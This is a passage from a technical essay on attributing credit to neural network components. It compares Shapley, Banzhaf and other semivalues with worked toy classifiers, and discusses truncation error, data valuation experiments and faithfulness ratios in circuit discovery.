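$$V(N)-V(S_{\text{stop}}).$$

The score at which the algorithm stops replaces V(∅). If the threshold lies just above a flat dead region, the two scores are equal and truncation doesn't change the credits. With a threshold of 20%, for example, the algorithm always stops when the three-component classifier scores 10%, so the credits are exact.

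A threshold of 40% is too high for that classifier. When B is ablated first, accuracy falls from 90% to 30% and the algorithm stops, so it doesn't credit the 20 points that A and C still provide together. Those points belong to C in one order and to A in another. Averaged over the six orders, A and C therefore each lose 20/6 = 3.33 points of credit, while B's credit is unchanged.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
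|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact credits | 36.67 | 26.67 | 16.67 | 80 |
| Threshold of 40% | 33.33 | 26.67 | 13.33 | 73.33 |

An error in V(∅) alone would have shifted all three credits equally. Truncation reduces the credit of components whose contributions lie below the threshold, so it can also change the ranking.

Ghorbani and Zou give two accuracy thresholds for Inception-v3, 20% in one appendix and 10% in another. The network still functions at both thresholds. At 20%, it does 200 times better than chance, and restoring or removing filters can still change its accuracy.

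With a threshold of 20%, the contributions in each order sum to just over 54 points on average, and with 10%, to just over 64. The gap between the full and fully ablated networks is about 74 points, so the estimates leave out up to 27% of the total at the 20% threshold and up to 13% at the 10% threshold. The two appendices' different thresholds change the sum by about 10 points.

The threshold for SqueezeNet is 60%, so the contributions in an order sum to at least 38 points. The gap is either 38 or 58 points. If Ghorbani and Zou kept this threshold for the second test set, where a constant answer scores 50%, their estimates could omit up to 10 of the 34.9 points in the gap.

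As another shortcut, the algorithm stops sampling a filter once its estimated credit is precise enough to tell whether the filter belongs in the top 100. Different filters' credits are then averages over different sets of orders, so they may not add up exactly even to the truncated total.

These shortcuts barely changed the ranking. On SqueezeNet, the fast estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling. But a rank correlation doesn't show whether part of the total is missing, because it would be just as high if every credit were a quarter too small.

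## Attribution rules that drop the efficiency axiom

A researcher who only wants to rank components has little need for a correct total, and could drop the efficiency axiom while keeping the other requirements. In the 1970s, Dubey and colleagues worked out which rules satisfy the remaining requirements. They considered efficiency natural for dividing a payoff fairly, but also wanted to cover rules that measure the prospects of playing different roles in a game.

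### Semivalues

Linearity, symmetry and the null-component axiom are too weak on their own, because a rule that doubles every Shapley value satisfies all three. Dubey and colleagues keep linearity and symmetry and add two conditions, from which the null-component axiom follows:

- Projection: if every component adds a fixed amount of its own to any coalition, each component's credit is that amount.
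- Monotonicity: if restoring a component never lowers the score of any coalition, no component gets negative credit.

A rule that meets all four conditions is a semivalue. Projection fixes the scale, which excludes the doubled Shapley values. Monotonicity excludes rules such as twice the Shapley value minus the leave-one-out effect, which meets the other three conditions. In the three-component classifier, that rule would give A, B and C −6.67 points each, even though restoring a component never lowers accuracy.

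For a fixed list of n components, the semivalues are exactly the rules of the form

$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_{|S|}\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big],\qquad w_s\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}w_s=1.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of s components that lack i, so the weights form a probability distribution over coalitions. The credit is the component's expected marginal contribution to a random coalition, as Carreras and Giménez (2010) point out in *Semivalues*.

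The main theorem needs one more condition. The rule must cover lists of every length, and adding a null component to a list must leave the other components' credits unchanged. Dubey and colleagues prove that every such rule then comes from exactly one probability distribution ξ over the numbers from 0 to 1:

$$\psi_i=\int_0^1 m_i(p)\,d\xi(p).$$

Here $m_i(p)$ is again the average marginal contribution of component i when each of the others is intact with probability p. Conversely, every distribution ξ gives a semivalue.

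| Distribution over p | Rule |
|---|---|
| All values from 0 to 1 equally likely | Shapley value |
| Always 1/2 | Banzhaf value |
| Always one chosen p | Weighted Banzhaf value |
| Always 1 | Leave-one-out effect |
| Always 0 | Effect of restoring the component to the fully ablated network |

The condition about null components excludes some rules. For example, a rule for three components could use only the coalitions with exactly one component intact, each with weight 1/2, and give A, B and C credits of 30, 20 and 10. If we add a null component D, each old coalition appears twice, with and without D, so its old weight must equal the sum of two new weights. The old weights for sizes 0 and 2 were zero, so the new weights for sizes 0, 1, 2 and 3 must all be zero. Therefore no rule for four components agrees with this one.

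### Totals as slopes of the random-ablation curve

A's marginal contributions to the four coalitions without it are 0, 40, 20 and 80, so its Banzhaf value, which is their average, is 35.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 35 | 25 | 15 | 75 |
| Shapley value | 36.67 | 26.67 | 16.67 | 80 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 80 | 60 | 40 | 180 |

The first and last sums are the slopes of the classifier's random-ablation curve at p = 1/2 and p = 1. In general, a semivalue's credits sum to the curve's average slope when p is drawn from ξ. For the Shapley value, this average is the curve's total rise.

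Carreras and Giménez calculate such sums from all-or-nothing scores. If the score is 1 when every component in a particular group of t is present and 0 otherwise, the weighted Banzhaf credits sum to $t\,p^{t-1}$. At p = 1/2, this is 1 for a pair and 0.75 for a group of three. The classifier's 60 points from pairs therefore count once in the Banzhaf total and its 20 points from the group of three count 0.75 times, for a total of 75. Under leave-one-out, points from a pair count twice and points from a group of three count three times.

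For any network, the slope must equal the total rise at some p between 0 and 1. For the classifier this happens at about p = 0.53, where the weighted Banzhaf credits are 37.2, 26.7 and 16.1 and sum to 80. But this p differs between networks, so no single weighted Banzhaf value has the correct total for all of them.

### The two jobs of the efficiency axiom

Efficiency constrains the total and also fixes how much each coalition size counts. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantity that shows the connection. It is the average score of all coalitions with c components minus the average for those with c − 1, and it measures the effect of adding one more component, regardless of which one. The classifier's average accuracies for sizes 0 to 3 are 10%, 10%, 30% and 90%, so the three differences are 0, 20 and 60 percentage points.

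The credits of any semivalue sum to n times a weighted average of these steps. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the last step, so its total is 3 × 60 = 180. The Banzhaf value gives the steps weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its total is 3 × (0 + 10 + 15) = 75. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the sum of the steps for every possible network. Since the steps can take any values, each weight must be 1/n, and those are the Shapley weights.

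*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) proves a more general version, that two semivalues with the same total for every scoring function are the same rule. Fixing the total for all networks therefore also fixes the weights.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, describe a related result that doesn't assume symmetry. Suppose a rule credits each component with a weighted average of its marginal contributions, where the weights may differ between components. The rule is efficient if and only if it averages over orders of the components. Averaging over orders implies efficiency by the telescoping argument, and Robert Weber proved the converse in 1988.

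Attributions can sum to the correct total without using the Shapley weights. Multiplying the classifier's Banzhaf values by 80/75 makes them sum to the gap and keeps the Banzhaf weighting of coalition sizes. The multiplier differs from one score to another, so the rescaled rule is no longer linear. Doubling the Shapley values keeps their equal weighting of coalition sizes, but they no longer sum to the gap.

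When two components merge into one, the merged component's Banzhaf value equals the sum of the two separate values, as Gevaert and Saeys explain. The Shapley value lacks this property. Merging B and C in the classifier leaves two components, and accuracy is 90% when both are intact and 10% otherwise. The merged component gets 40 points under either rule. The separate Banzhaf values of B and C, 25 and 15, also sum to 40, but their Shapley values sum to 43.33.

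This is useful when it is unclear whether to list neurons separately or together, but it covers only one merger of two components at a time. A's Banzhaf value rises from 35 to 40 when B and C merge, and merging all three gives a single component with 80 points, although their separate values add up to 75.

### Rankings without efficiency

Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency isn't essential in machine learning because multiplying every Shapley value by a positive constant changes the total but not the order. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) say it is common to regard the axiom as redundant when only rankings matter. The argument holds for rescaling, but replacing the Shapley value with another semivalue can change the order because it changes the weights on coalition sizes.

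This problem does not appear in the three-component classifier, because every semivalue that puts some weight on p above 0 ranks A first, B second and C third. A second invented classifier, with four components W, X, Y and Z, shows the problem. Its accuracy is 10% when all four are ablated. W adds 18 points to any coalition. X, Y and Z together add 60 points if all three are intact and nothing otherwise.

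| Rule | W | X, Y and Z, each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 18 | 15 | 63 |
| Shapley value | 18 | 20 | 78 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 18 | 60 | 198 |

The Banzhaf value ranks W first, and the other two rules rank it last. X contributes only when Y and Z are both intact, which happens in a quarter of the coalitions but a third of the orders. A weighted Banzhaf value gives X, Y and Z 60p² points each, so W ranks first when p is below about 0.55.

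The Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank components differently only when there are at least four components. With two, all semivalues give the same ranking. With three, the difference between the Shapley and Banzhaf values is the same for every component (1.67 points for A, B and C), so both rank the components the same way.

Neither V(∅) nor V(N) affects the order in which any semivalue ranks players, and the same is true of the Shapley value, so avoiding V(∅) is not a good reason to drop efficiency from a ranking either. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by citing a proof that a semivalue ranks players in the same order as an additive model fitted by least squares to every coalition except ∅ and N. The choice of semivalue determines only how much weight each coalition size gets in the fit.

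### Why half-intact networks can give no credit

For someone who cares about the total, a weighted Banzhaf value seems to remove the fully ablated network from the calculation. That network's value, V(∅), has weight −(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ in each credit, which is effectively zero for Inception-v3 (n = 17,216 filters) at any p used in practice.

The fully ablated model can still affect Banzhaf values when the list of neurons is short. In Llama-3.2-1B, restoring just one of the four critical neurons closes about 11.2 nats of an 11.4-nat gap. If restoring more neurons never raises the loss, the four neurons' Banzhaf values sum to between 5.7 and 5.9 nats, about 5.6 of which come from comparisons with the fully ablated model. At p = 0.9, those comparisons would contribute only about 0.04 nats to the total.

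Long lists of components have a different problem, because most coalitions contain about half of the components. Naudot and colleagues plot the weights by coalition size for eight players, which is also the number of neuron pairs in the worm experiments. For each pair's credit, the Banzhaf value puts 55% of its weight on coalitions with three or four of the other seven pairs, and less than 1% on the empty coalition. The Shapley value puts 12.5% on each coalition size.

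For Inception-v3, a coalition drawn at random for the Banzhaf value has about 8,608 intact filters, with a standard deviation of 66. The network needs roughly 15,500 intact filters to work when they are chosen at random, and the chance of drawing a coalition that large is less than one in 10²⁷⁰⁰. A carefully chosen half of the filters might work, but random sampling would never find it. Restoring one filter to a randomly drawn coalition changes nothing, so every filter's Banzhaf value is near zero, and an estimated ranking would be almost entirely noise.

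Li and colleagues' additive model fails in the same way. At p = 1/2, the fit would use thousands of networks that all score about the same, so it would give every filter a coefficient near zero.

If the score keeps changing after the network fails, the credits can be misleading rather than close to zero. In Faumi and Sumanathilaka's GPT-2 experiment, the logit difference was −0.04 with 30% of the neurons intact and −0.90 with 70%, an average slope of −2.15. The neurons' Banzhaf values would therefore sum to about −2, even though the intact model scores about 3 higher than the fully ablated one.

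### What choosing p commits one to

For Inception-v3, p has to be above 0.9 to avoid dead networks. It also can't be too close to 1, because removing 20 random filters doesn't change the accuracy, so most leave-one-out effects must be close to zero. The informative values of p are those where the random-ablation curve is steep, so an experimenter should measure the curve before choosing p.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of attribution rule. The table again uses the idealised network with two duplicate filters. This network has 17,216 filters and needs more than 90% of them, including at least one of the duplicates.

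| Rule | Ordinary filter | Each duplicate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value, p = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted Banzhaf value, p = 0.9 | 0.74 | 4.3 | about 12,800 |
| Weighted Banzhaf value, p = 0.95 | 0 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Leave-one-out effect, p = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.004 | 0.37 | 74 |

At p = 0.9, a typical coalition is right at the failure threshold, so an ordinary filter has about a 1% chance of being the one that keeps the network working. At p = 0.95, about 860 filters are missing, the network is well above the threshold, and ordinary filters get no credit. The duplicates still get credit because each has a 5% chance of being needed. Both sets of credits are correct, but they describe the network at different levels of damage.

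A real network probably fails less abruptly, which would make the totals less extreme. But the experimenter still has to choose how much damage the credits should describe by choosing p, and the same p won't suit every network. SqueezeNet tolerates more damage than Inception-v3, so p = 0.85 might work for SqueezeNet but would be useless for Inception-v3. Credits computed at different values of p are not on a common scale, because each total is the slope at its own p. The experimenter also loses the merging property at any p other than 1/2.

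A distribution over several values of p reduces the dependence on any one of them. If restoring a filter has no effect below p = 0.9, spreading ξ evenly between 0.9 and 1 gives

$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{0.1}\int_{0.9}^{1}m_i(p)\,dp=10\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value. Every credit is ten times larger and the ranking stays the same. For a network with a flat dead region, then, the large share of Shapley weight that falls on dead networks shrinks the credits without disturbing their order. It wastes measurements, but so does any method that samples those networks without need, and truncation already avoids most of that cost.

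The strongest practical reason for choosing a single p may be ease of estimation. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) estimate a player's Banzhaf value by taking the average score of the sampled coalitions that include the player and subtracting the average score of those that don't. For A in the three-component classifier, these averages are 45% and 10%, which gives 35. Each measurement helps estimate every player's credit, and Wang and Jia's bound on the number of measurements is smaller by a factor of n than the bound for sampling each player separately. The same subtraction gives $m_i(p)$ at any p, provided the experimenter keeps each component intact independently with probability p.

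### Evidence from training data and input features

Most experiments on semivalues other than the Shapley value concern training examples or input features. In data valuation, which assigns credit to training examples for improving the trained model, Kwon and Zou write that efficiency "might not be sensible nor verifiable in practice". They make the common mistake of giving the total credit as the full dataset's score, without subtracting the empty dataset's score, but their argument about weights doesn't depend on this.

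They object that large datasets make individual examples hard to tell apart. They took 200 training examples, gave 10% of them a wrong label, and measured how much correctly labelled and mislabelled examples added to datasets of each size. The two groups differed clearly for small datasets, but beyond about 150 examples their confidence bands overlapped on every dataset. In simulations with 500 examples, the signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as the dataset grew.

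Beta Shapley therefore lets the user move weight towards small datasets. It takes ξ to be a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with density proportional to

$$p^{\beta-1}(1-p)^{\alpha-1}.$$

The parameters are written in the order (α, β). Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value. The average p is 1/17 for Beta(16, 1), which therefore concentrates on very small datasets, and 16/17 for Beta(1, 16). As β grows with α fixed at 1, the rule approaches leave-one-out.

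Wang and Jia worried instead that training a neural network twice on the same data gives two different scores. They computed values for 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five training runs that differed only in their random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. A ranking that changes almost completely from run to run is useless for finding bad data.

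They also prove that no semivalue withstands more noise than the Banzhaf value. Their measure, the safety margin, is the smallest disturbance of the scores that could reverse the order of two clearly different examples. With 20 examples, the Banzhaf value's margin is 512 times that of leave-one-out and about 39 times that of the Shapley value. Intuitively, a rule with unequal weights is vulnerable to errors in the few coalitions it weights most heavily.

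The practical gains were smaller. Wang and Jia compared seven rules on 13 datasets by training a network more often on highly valued examples. Banzhaf values gave the highest average accuracy on 11 of the 13, counting one tie, but often by a small margin. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy was 64.2% with Banzhaf values, 63.5% with Shapley values and 60.9% with no weighting.

In a second test, Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values. The results were mixed, although they describe the Banzhaf value as best overall. The Banzhaf value had the highest F1 score on six datasets, the Shapley value and Beta(4, 1) on three each, and leave-one-out on one. The average F1 over all 13 datasets was 0.35 for the Shapley value, 0.33 for the Banzhaf value and 0.12 for leave-one-out, and random flagging would score about 0.10. Dropping efficiency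 therefore brought no consistent gain in this task.

The informative set sizes were different for input features. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) simulated a linear model with 100 features whose pairwise correlations were all 0.6. They revealed features to the model in order of credit and summed the distances between its predictions and the prediction with every feature present. A lower sum means a better ranking. Ranking features by their contributions to almost complete sets worked better than ranking them by Shapley value, but those contributions were also the hardest to estimate.

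| Rule | Prediction error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

WeightedSHAP tries several weightings of the coalition sizes, 13 in the experiments on real datasets, and keeps the one that does best on a measure the user has chosen. The Shapley weights are among the candidates, so it can't do worse than the Shapley value on that measure when it evaluates the measure exactly. Its lower prediction error is therefore partly a result of how it selects the weights. The more convincing evidence is that it also did better on measures it had not optimised. On a dataset about aircraft wings, for instance, it reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with ten features, a level the Shapley ranking never reached.

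### From data and features to components

Small coalitions were the most informative in Beta Shapley's tests, and large ones were the most informative in the simulation for WeightedSHAP. Neither result directly shows which sizes to use for network components, but data valuation's preference for small coalitions is wrong for a network like Inception-v3, because a network with only a few of its filters doesn't work at all, whereas a model trained on a few examples often works a little. Beta(1, 16) puts 81% of its weight on values of p above 0.9, compared with 10% for the Shapley value and almost none for Beta(16, 1).

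Yet Beta(1, 16) was among the weakest rules for finding mislabelled data. On the nine smaller datasets where Wang and Jia could run it, its average F1 was 0.15, compared with 0.44 for the Shapley value. An experimenter who used those results to choose a rule for filters would reject the setting most likely to produce usable credits.

The guarantee for the Banzhaf value doesn't carry over to such a network either. It covers pairs of players in which one's average contribution exceeds the other's by at least a fixed amount at every coalition size. In a dead region, the average difference between any two filters is zero, so no pair qualifies. The noise also differs, because ablation doesn't change the network's weights. Scoring the same coalition twice on the same images therefore gives the same result, unless the replacement activations are random.

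WeightedSHAP's general approach seems easier to adapt, because the experimenter can choose the weights by testing them on the network. One could compare several distributions over p by how quickly accuracy falls when the highest-ranked filters are ablated, then confirm the choice on held-out images. The credits would then suit that kind of ablation, but they might not suit another purpose, such as finding the filters that a small working network should keep.

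Trying several weightings need not multiply the number of measurements. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, list model components among the units that these rules could credit. They study estimators that sample coalitions and correct for how likely each coalition was to be sampled. This correction lets one set of measurements be used for several semivalues, as long as the sampling covers every coalition that each semivalue uses. In practice it must cover them well, and a sample of half-intact networks would be nearly useless for estimating credits at p = 0.95. They also fit a simple approximation to the scores and use the measurements to correct its errors. This approximation could capture the constant score of a dead region from few measurements.

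Li and colleagues doubt that changing the weights is enough, because every semivalue is still linear. They judge a ranking by adding players in that order and summing the scores after each addition. They give two scoring functions for four players, and for each one the Shapley ranking achieves the highest possible total. When they add the two functions together, the Shapley ranking of the result achieves the lowest. Accuracy is an average over images, so ranking components by Shapley value could likewise give the best possible order for each of two images and the worst possible order for the two together. Li and colleagues propose rules that drop linearity along with efficiency, and report that these can rank players better than semivalues do. For components, dropping linearity would mean losing the ability to average credits over images or combine them across hospitals.

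## Rescaling credits and other ways to divide a fixed total

Attribution rules that drop efficiency give different totals for the same network, so 25 points under one rule can't be compared with 25 points under another. Percentages always sum to 100, but converting credits to percentages doesn't solve this, because each percentage is a share of a total that depends on the fully ablated network's score.

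### Percentages of the intact score

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Its average score was 337. They estimated a Shapley value for each neuron and connection from 1,000 random orders. They write that these values sum to the intact network's score, so an element with a credit of 80 accounts for 23% of the network's performance.

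This is correct only if the fully lesioned network scores zero. A player that picks actions at random scores 148. Fakhar and Hilgetag's network scored 129 with shuffled connection weights and 175 with noise in place of the game screen. The table shows what share 80 points would be with each of these scores as the zero point.

| Zero point | Total to divide | Share for a credit of 80 (%) |
|---|---|---|
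| 0 | 337 | 24 |
| 129 (shuffled weights) | 208 | 38 |
| 148 (random play) | 189 | 42 |
| 175 (noise as input) | 162 | 49 |

None of these has to equal V(∅), the score of the fully lesioned network, which Fakhar and Hilgetag do not report. They lesioned a neuron by cutting its connections, so lesioning all 19 neurons has the same effect as lesioning all 51 connections. The six output neurons, one for each possible action, then receive no input and should have constant outputs, so the network would presumably repeat one action for the whole game. If that action is to do nothing, the network never shoots and scores zero, and 23% is about right. If the action is to shoot, the network probably hits some aliens.

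One of their control experiments suggests a higher V(∅). They calculated Shapley values for the connections of the noise-fed network and found none of considerable importance. With every connection cut, the input has no effect, so V(∅) is the same for noise as for the game. The credits in the noise-fed network must therefore sum to 175 − V(∅). If they are all close to zero, V(∅) is close to 175, and a credit of 80 is about half of the gap. This inference is rough, because 51 credits averaging 3.4 points would also sum to 175, and credits that small could be hard to detect.

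This problem doesn't affect the credits in points. Every complete order includes the fully lesioned network, so its score should be among the measurements. A reader with the full list of credits could also estimate that score by subtracting their sum from 337.

### Credits that sum to one

Kaufman and colleagues divide all the credits by their sum, which avoids the question of what the credits should total. This makes little difference for their yeast genes. The score is survival relative to normal yeast, so if no cells survive without the five genes, the credits already sum to one. Applying the Shapley formula to their condensed description of the data gives shares of 42.5% for RAD18, 24.7% for REV3, 18.5% for RAD24 and 14.3% for ELG1. If survival without all five genes were 5% instead of zero, RAD18's share would rise only to 43.7%.

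For the worms, the credits are normalised separately for each chemical, so the shares don't show how strongly the worms responded to each one. The neuron pair ASH has a negative share, so the other pairs' shares sum to more than 100%.

Shares become unstable when the gap is small. Pei's formula splits each Shapley value into an equal part of the gap and a correction. Dividing by the gap gives

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{c_i}{V(N)-V(\emptyset)},$$

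where $c_i$ is the correction, which is +10 for A, 0 for B and −10 for C in the three-component classifier. The table changes V(∅) alone.

| V(∅) | Gap | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 46 | 33 | 21 |
| 70 | 20 | 83 | 33 | −17 |
| 89 | 1 | 1,033 | 33 | −967 |
| 91 | −1 | −967 | 33 | 1,033 |

A has 20 more points of credit than C in every row, but in the last row A's share is the smallest because dividing by a negative number reverses the order. If V(∅) is exactly 90, the shares are undefined.

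Measurement errors also distort percentages more when the gap is small. Measuring V(∅) as 13 instead of 10 barely changes A's share, but measuring it as 73 instead of 70 raises A's share from 83% to 92%. It is safer to report credits in points, along with V(N) and V(∅). Readers can then calculate percentages and see whether the gap is large enough to make them useful.

### The share of the gap that a circuit recovers

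Faithfulness, the share of the gap that a circuit in a language model recovers, has the same denominator. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, uses this definition, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses the benchmark's measures to compare competing methods. Mueller and colleagues prefer this ratio to a plain difference between the circuit and the full model because a ratio of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the gap and a ratio of 1 means it scores the same as the full model.

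A circuit's faithfulness is not the sum of its components' shares of credit. In the classifier, A and B together score 50%, so they recover half of the 80-point gap, but their Shapley credits sum to 79% of it. C alone recovers nothing. The other 40 points appear only when C is combined with other components, and the Shapley value divides these points among the components needed to produce them.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* therefore adds a second test, called completeness, which ablates the circuit and leaves everything else running. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because it does the whole task alone and the rest of the network can't do any of it. The circuit of A and B has a faithfulness of 0.5 and a completeness of 0, so the network can't do the task without it, but it does only half the task alone.

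*Same Task, Different Circuits* describes faithfulness as typically between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't require this. A circuit has a faithfulness above 1 whenever it outscores the full model, which can happen if it leaves out components that push the output towards the wrong answer. If the empty network scores 10, the full network 60 and the circuit 90, the circuit's faithfulness is (90 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 1.6. The omitted components can have negative Shapley credits, and the circuit's credits then sum to more than the gap between the full and empty networks' scores.

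Such values are common on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. One of its two summary measures is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Size runs from 0 to 1, so this area is the average faithfulness over all sizes. Arora and colleagues report an average of 5.6 for their method on the official leaderboard and 1.95 for the runner-up. Values this high are possible because the score is the difference between two answers' logits, which has no upper limit, so a circuit can favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. A value of 5.6 therefore doesn't mean that a circuit recovers 560% of an ability in any ordinary sense.

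The benchmark's other measure is the average distance between faithfulness and 1. It penalises a circuit for overshooting as well as falling short, so it suits a researcher who wants to explain what the model actually does. Random selections of connections score between 0.68 and 0.75. The two largest sizes tested are 50% and 100% of the connections. If a random half recovers nothing, the distance is 1 up to the halfway point and then falls in a straight line to 0, for an average of 0.75. These models therefore probably have a large dead region too.

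Faithfulness-style ratios can also exceed 1 when researchers ablate the circuit itself. Removing part of a model sometimes does more damage than removing all of it, as in the GPT-2 experiment where a model missing 30% of its neurons scored the wrong name above the right one. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) caps the measured damage at 1, so a circuit gets no extra credit when ablating it does more damage than full ablation. The cap makes the measure easier to read, but it hides cases where partial ablation did more damage than full ablation.

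### Dividing by a gap close to zero

Faithfulness can also be far above 1 when the denominator is small. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. The table shows three multiple-choice questions about marketing. The score is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other three. The last column shows a bounded measure that they propose in place of faithfulness.

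| Question | Full model | Fully ablated | Circuit | Faithfulness | Bounded measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

The full ablation here replaces every signal with the signal from an altered question. On question 2, the ablated model favours the correct option more than the full model does, so the gap is negative. The circuit does worse than both models, yet its faithfulness is above 1. On question 3, the ablated model already scores 0.53, perhaps because it prefers a particular position in the list of options.

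The bounded measure divides the distance between the circuit and the full model by the size of the gap, caps the result at 1, and subtracts it from 1. This keeps the measure between 0 and 1, but it still depends on the gap. On question 1, the circuit's score differs from the full model's by 0.14, and the measure is 0. The same difference on question 3 would give about 0.67, because the gap there is more than three times as large.

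*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows how extreme the ratio can become in a test of whether GPT-2 small chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. For one sentence, a circuit of 31 connections had a faithfulness within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but with larger circuits the distance from 1 rose to about 80. The sentences with the most extreme values tended to have gaps close to zero. They also tended to have smaller differences between circuit and model before dividing by the gap. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extreme values come mostly from the division and do not mean that the circuits are bad.

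The order of averaging and dividing then matters a lot. *Same Task, Different Circuits* calculates the ratio for each prompt and averages the ratios, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* averages the scores first and divides once. Suppose two prompts have gaps of 4 and 0.1, and a circuit recovers 3.6 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The two ratios are 0.9 and 5, which average 2.95. Averaging the scores first gives 2.05/2.05, or 1.

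Dividing once, after averaging over prompts, is usually better because a prompt on which ablation changes almost nothing then has almost no influence. An experimenter can do the same with Shapley credits by averaging them in points over all prompts and then converting the averages to percentages. However, large positive and negative gaps on different prompts can cancel, leaving a perfect average.

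### Two repairs of the Banzhaf value

One repair is to multiply the classifier's Banzhaf values of 35, 25 and 15 by 80/75, which gives 37.33, 26.67 and 16. This keeps the ranking and still gives a null component zero.

The cost is linearity. The table rescales two parts of the classifier's accuracy separately and then together.

| Part of the score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points from pairs, multiplier 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
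| 20 points from all three, multiplier 4/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 20 |
| Sum of the two rows | 36.67 | 26.67 | 16.67 | 80 |
| Whole score, multiplier 80/75 | 37.33 | 26.67 | 16 | 80 |

The rescaled credits for the whole score aren't the sum of the rescaled credits for its parts. If the parts were two sets of test images, the experimenter would have to choose whether to rescale the credits before or after combining the sets.

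The third row of the table contains the Shapley values. The Shapley and Banzhaf rules both divide an all-or-nothing score equally among the components it requires, and differ only in the total credit they assign. Rescaling the Banzhaf credits for each of these scores separately, so that they sum to the score, therefore gives the Shapley value.

Multiplying every credit by the same number can also fail badly. In the GPT-2 experiment, the Banzhaf values would sum to about −2 and the gap is about 3. The multiplier would therefore be about −1.5, which would reverse the sign of every credit and the ranking. If the leave-one-out effects are all zero, no multiplier can make them sum to the gap.

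Different rules can also give different credits even when the total is correct, and the choice of p in the weighted Banzhaf value matters as much after rescaling as before. In the idealised network with two duplicate filters, the weighted Banzhaf value rescaled to 74 points gives each duplicate about 0.025 points at p = 0.9 and 37 points at p = 0.95.

The other repair adds an equal amount to every credit. For the classifier, this amount is 5/3, or about 1.67 points, and the result happens to equal the Shapley values. The correction is linear and never changes the ranking. But if the classifier has a fourth component, D, that never affects the score, D still receives a quarter of the missing 5 points, or 1.25, and the credits of A, B and C become 36.25, 26.25 and 16.25. Adding more null components would lower these three credits further.

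Excluding null components from the correction would solve this problem but break linearity again. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, so any other method must violate at least one.

### Equal surplus rules

Some rules distribute the gap without averaging over all coalitions. The equal surplus rule first gives each component the effect of restoring it alone to the fully ablated network. It then divides whatever is left of the gap equally:

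$$e_i=V(\{i\})-V(\emptyset)+\frac{1}{n}\Big[V(N)-V(\emptyset)-\sum_j\big(V(\{j\})-V(\emptyset)\big)\Big].$$

In the classifier, every component has a solo effect of zero, so each gets 80/3, or 26.67 points. The rule gives A and C the same credit, although every point of accuracy above chance depends on A.

Its mirror image starts from the leave-one-out effects of 80, 60 and 40. Their sum exceeds the gap by 100 points, so the rule subtracts 33.33 from each, leaving 46.67, 26.67 and 6.67. Averaging the results of the two rules gives 36.67, 26.67 and 16.67, which are again the Shapley values.

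This agreement is exact for any network with three components. Hiraki and colleagues show that the average also equals the Shapley value for more than three components if the score contains no interactions among three or more players. They developed the idea for input features as an alternative to SHAP that takes less computation. For n features, it needs at most 2n + 2 scores instead of 2ⁿ, because it uses only the empty set, single features, sets that lack one feature and the full set.

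The plain average violates the null-component axiom, since it gives D −2.5 points when D is added to the classifier. Hiraki and colleagues fix this by giving zero to every player whose solo and leave-one-out effects are both zero. The other players start with the average of their two effects and share the remaining correction equally. Their method, ESENSC, gives D zero and restores the credits of A, B and C to their Shapley values.

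For four or more players, Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five conditions, including efficiency, the null-player condition and a limit of 2n + 2 on the number of coalitions whose scores can affect the result. In their tests on house prices, ESENSC came close to exact SHAP, often closer than popular sampling methods did.

In the second invented classifier, W always adds 18 points, while X, Y and Z add 60 only when all three are intact. Every rule in the table divides the same gap of 78 points, but this example shows how far the rules can differ when an interaction involves more than two components.

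| Rule | W | X, Y and Z, each |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 18 | 20 |
| Banzhaf value, multiplied by 78/63 | 22.29 | 18.57 |
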